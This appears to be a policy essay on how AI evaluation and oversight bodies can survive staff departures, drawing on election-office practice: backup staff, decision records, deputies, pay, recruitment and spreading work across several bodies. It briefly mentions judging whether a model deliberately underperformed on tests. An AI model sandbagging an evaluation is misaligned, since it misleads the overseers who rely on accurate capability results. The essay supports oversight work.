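Suppose the body has 20 critical tasks, such as running the biology tests or judging whether a model deliberately underperformed. If only one person can do each task and 12.3 percent of staff leave in a year, two or three tasks will, on average, be left with no one who can do them. If two people can do each task and they leave independently, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.123², or 1.5 percent, and the average falls to 0.3 tasks a year.

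Departures are often connected. Two evaluators who signed the same contested report may receive the same threats, or one company may hire them both. Each evaluator's backup should therefore come from a different team where possible.

Election offices have tried several ways to build this kind of reserve. Ada County, Idaho, struggled to find temporary workers who could process same-day voter registrations quickly and accurately. Its election office had sometimes borrowed staff from another division of the clerk's office, and McLaughlin and Handy describe how it made this arrangement formal. The county budgeted for the loan periods, added election work to the borrowed team's duties and raised the team's pay by $1 an hour. It now has eight people who can fill various election roles.

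Cobb County, Georgia, moved experienced temporary workers into permanent part-time posts. Its election director, Tate Fall, believes the 2024 election would have gone less well without the office's new positions. Both measures rate only as adopted, because the evidence comes from the offices themselves and nobody has compared them with similar counties. Borrowing employees also has a drawback, since their usual work may suffer and their own managers may want them back.

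An AI body could borrow engineers who build AI tools elsewhere in its ministry, but it would have to vet them well in advance. The AI Security Institute notes that its two lower levels of national security clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. Borrowed staff should also help with a real evaluation every few months, because what they learned a year ago may not work on current models.

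### Recording procedures and reasons

*The knowledge deficit*, a NASS paper by the vendor Civic Roundtable, recommends requiring a handover before anyone leaves. A departing official would explain why she carried out each policy as she did and list the people who helped her with particular problems. The advice is sensible, but the paper offers no evidence that offices following it do better.

A handover at the end also assumes that there is time for one. Collin Burns was out of CAISSI within days, and a dismissed evaluator may lose access to her files the same afternoon. It is safer to record the reasons when the team makes the decision. A one-page record should cover:

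- what the team decided, and which alternatives it rejected
- the evidence, including any results that pointed the other way
- any disagreement within the team, by role instead of name
- what new evidence would justify a different decision
- anything the company informally agreed to.

Suppose a team reports that a model completed 32 of 100 hacking tasks. The first attempt produced 12, better tools raised the score to 31, and the team stopped after another week added one more. A successor who sees only the final score cannot tell whether more work might have doubled it. If the team also recorded how the score changed, she knows that the team had probably reached the limit of its methods, and she can try again when new tools appear.

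Testing procedures are becoming easier to share. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which links AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union, completed its first best-practice guidance. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance covers test settings, scoring criteria, ways to get the best performance from a model, logs and common debugging problems. Staff who follow it should leave tests that someone new can repeat. The guidance is too new to rate above "adopted".

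### Deputies who can take over

Gronke and colleagues found that only 32 percent of election offices had a succession plan for their chief in 2024. Of the rest, a third said it was too soon to plan, another third said planning was not their role, and 15 percent said they had no time. An AI oversight body can address the second reason by writing succession planning into its head's job description.

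Deputies have replaced departing election officials in several of the western counties that Issue One studied. After Washoe County, Nevada, dismissed its registrar, the commission appointed her deputy, Andrew McDonald, who had also worked in election offices in Las Vegas and San Diego. In Utah County, Utah, the deputy, Josh Daniels, took over when the clerk became a county commissioner in 2021. Cochise County instead hired directors from outside and kept losing them.

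A deputy has experience but faces the same pressure. Daniels chose not to run again, largely because local politicians were giving credence to election conspiracy theories. In Washoe, the dismissed registrar accuses the county of coercion and retaliation, and the commission that removed her also chose her successor. These cases show that a deputy can fill a gap quickly, but not that the office then ran better than it would have under an outsider, so the measure is rated as adopted.

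Britain's AI Security Institute has had high turnover among its leaders. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, a former AI chief at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott as interim director. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that Henry de Zoete became director in August 2026. The chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and a research director, Yarin Gal, have also left those posts. The institute has continued to publish evaluations, helped by a technical staff of more than 100, by its own count. This suggests that a large enough staff can keep the work going when leaders leave, but it is weaker evidence about departures under intimidation, because nobody has reported that hostility drove any of these leaders out.

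The institute now also has some cover at director level. De Zoete and Burnikell both signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) as directors, so if one left, the other could carry on the next day.

### What keeps new and experienced workers

Research on poll workers, the temporary staff who run polling places, suggests that newcomers and veterans stay for different reasons. Lamb, Burden and Stein (2025), in *Staffing Elections*, surveyed 4,529 people in 19 jurisdictions who had worked in the 2020 election and asked whether they would work again in November 2022. Among those with a year's experience or less, 52 percent said it was very likely, compared with 83 percent of those with two to five years and about 90 percent of those with more.

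Newcomers who had clashed with poll watchers, the observers sent by parties and candidates, were 23 percentage points less likely to give that answer. Such clashes made no significant difference among experienced workers. Fair pay also mattered slightly more to newcomers, with greater satisfaction with pay associated with a rise of 5.5 points for them and 1.4 points for experienced workers. Experienced workers were more likely to return if they felt positive about the work, for instance because voters appreciated them and elected officials supported them. Neither group's opinion of its training made a difference.

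Lamb and colleagues think veterans may have learned to cope with disruptive watchers. Survivor bias could produce the same pattern, because workers who could not stand conflict may have quit years earlier. The analysis of newcomers also rests on only 480 people, and it measured whether they intended to return rather than whether they did. Poll workers, many of them retired, work a few days a year for little money, so an evaluator choosing a career may weigh pay differently.

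Lamb and colleagues suggest shielding new workers from conflict at first. An AI body could easily do this by keeping first-year evaluators out of hostile meetings with companies and having experienced colleagues answer for contested findings. No one appears to have tested such a policy. Each evaluator's protection would also have to end after a year or so, or the same few veterans would take all the abuse.

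Peer support is also mostly untested. State associations of election officials offer advice and mentoring, and Wendy Sartory Link, who runs elections in Palm Beach County, Florida, told Issue One that they "have people who understand what you're going through". Peer support therefore belongs in the adopted grade. AI evaluators have fewer colleagues to turn to, and those in the same office may be under the same pressure. A monthly confidential call among a dozen evaluators from different countries would cost almost nothing. Participants should not discuss test results or company secrets.

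### Pay

British evaluators earn well by government standards. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team*, a job advertisement that closed on 30 September 2026, offered researchers and engineers between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. Each salary combines an ordinary civil service base with a technical allowance:

| Level | Base | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
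| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance lets the institute pay far more than the usual scale without changing that scale for everyone else. But the employer's pension contribution of 28.97 percent applies only to the base, so nearly half of the salary at the top level earns no contribution. The advertised totals also seem not to have risen. An earlier, undated advertisement from the AI Security Institute offered the same £85,000 to £95,000 at level 4, but with a base of £42,495, compared with £47,355 now, so the allowance has shrunk by the amount the base has risen.

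Election offices have no such allowance, so they have to argue that a job belongs in a higher grade. Catherine McMullen, the clerk of Clackamas County, Oregon, documented how much independent judgement her staff's work required and got posts moved from "senior specialist" to the better-paid "analyst" class. McLaughlin and Handy warn that pay studies often compare a job with similar ones nearby, and so show only that those are underpaid too. An AI body would make the same mistake if it compared its salaries only with other government posts.

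General pay rises are an expensive way to keep people. For the team of 40, an extra £10,000 for each of about 38 staff would cost £380,000 a year. If that cut departures from 12.3 to 7.9 percent, the body would gain 2.4 trained evaluators at about £158,000 each, more than the top salary on the institute's scale. Targeted rises for people whose skills are hardest to replace would be cheaper, though colleagues may resent them. Pay counts as only weakly tested, because the poll worker survey compared people who felt fairly paid with people who did not, and the differences were small.

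Promotion can also keep people from leaving. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports that rigid promotion structures frustrate staff in Britain. McLaughlin and Handy suggest grades that employees can climb as they gain skills, without waiting for someone above them to leave.

### Recruitment

Reed College reports that the share of election officials who would encourage their child to pursue a career in local election administration fell from 41 percent in 2020 to 22 percent in 2024. Over the same period, the share who felt able to balance work and home fell from 54 to 34 percent.

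The question measures what officials would advise their children, and nobody knows how many children follow that advice. The answers are still worrying, because people often hear about an obscure profession from someone who works in it. Almost two-thirds of officials also told Gronke and colleagues that hiring had become harder, mostly because applicants lacked experience or skills. An AI body could ask its evaluators each year whether they would recommend the job to a talented friend. A sudden drop in the share who say yes might come months before resignations.

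Arizona has tried to create experienced applicants. In 2024 its fellowship placed students and recent graduates in county election offices for five months and paid each a $15,000 stipend. According to Issue One, researchers found that the programme increased interest in election work and eased staff shortages. People interested in election work may not take jobs in it, so the fellowship rates as adopted until someone compares how many fellows and similar non-fellows go on to work in election offices.

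A fellowship would suit AI oversight because part of the training would happen before hiring. If a fellow learned in five months what a new employee would learn in the same time, she would need only seven more months of training after joining. The oversight body would also have seen her work, which is better evidence than an interview.

### Spreading oversight over several bodies

Deputies and documents are little help if a government closes the whole office. Elections are harder to stop because no single office runs them. When the Justice Department wanted ballots set aside in October 2026, it had to ask states and counties, and their refusal forced the dispute into court. A single national election office might have complied if its director had been replaced. Decentralisation is therefore rated as having held, though much of the protection came from judges, and the department could still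 send the same warning letter to every state in a day.

AI oversight has the beginnings of a similar structure in NAAIMES, which brings together Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK government announced that the network had dropped "safety" from its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator. NAAIMES (2026) describes its purpose as building internationally recognised ways to measure advanced AI. It is a forum for methods and cannot make a company hand over a model.

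The network's members also answer to their own governments. NIST (2026), the standards institute that houses CAISSI, wrote that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. That is normal for a government agency, but it means other members cannot count on CAISSI to help them test an American model if the U.S. government objects.

| If a national institute stopped testing | What could it take over? | Who could stop it too? |
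|---|---|---|
| Another national institute | Open-weight models, and closed ones if companies agree | Its own ministers, or the companies |
| The EU AI Office | Models on the European market, using legal powers | The European Commission |
| A US state agency | Companies' safety documents, but probably little testing | State politicians, or Congress by overriding state law |
| A private evaluator | Tests under contract | The company, or the evaluator's funders |

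Most of these bodies share a weakness because they need access to models from the same few American companies. If three bodies each have a 20 percent chance of being unable to test in a given year, and their problems are unrelated, the chance that all three fail together is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. An additional 10 percent chance that one government persuades the companies to shut out all three raises the figure to nearly 11 percent. The White House's request to American companies in September 2026 was this kind of event. County clerks don't face this risk because they hold their own ballots.

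A network therefore protects well against the loss of one institute's staff but poorly against the loss of access. Legal powers like those of the EU's AI Office would do more to protect access than an eleventh member would.

### The price of having several bodies

Separate bodies repeat one another's work. If three institutes each run the same $1 million evaluation, the second result is a valuable check on the first, but the third probably adds much less. The institutes also compete for the same few specialists, as neighbouring counties do for election staff.

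Spreading people out also makes each team more fragile. A team of 40 can assign two people to each of 20 critical tasks, with each person covering only one. If the same people were split into four teams of ten that each did all 20 tasks, each person would have to cover four tasks to keep two people on each. Dividing the tasks among the teams would avoid this, but then no other team could take over if one closed.

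Uneven quality may be the most serious drawback. A weak team may fail to bring out a model's full capabilities and report a reassuringly low score, which the developer can then quote instead of a better team's alarming one. Divided responsibility can also confuse the public about whom to blame. In Alabama, McLaughlin and Handy found probate judges, circuit clerks, sheriffs and boards of registrars each running part of a county's election.

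The sensible compromise is to divide most of the work and duplicate only the tests where a mistake could kill many people. To choose those tests, institutes could follow the advice of France's institute, summarised by the AI Security Institute, that evaluators with limited resources first ask which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. For each duplicated test, two institutes in different countries should both keep the code, results and decision records, as far as their agreements with companies allow. Once a year they could swap files and each repeat one of the other's evaluations, as a newcomer would in the test suggested earlier, while the staff who can fill gaps in the files still work there.
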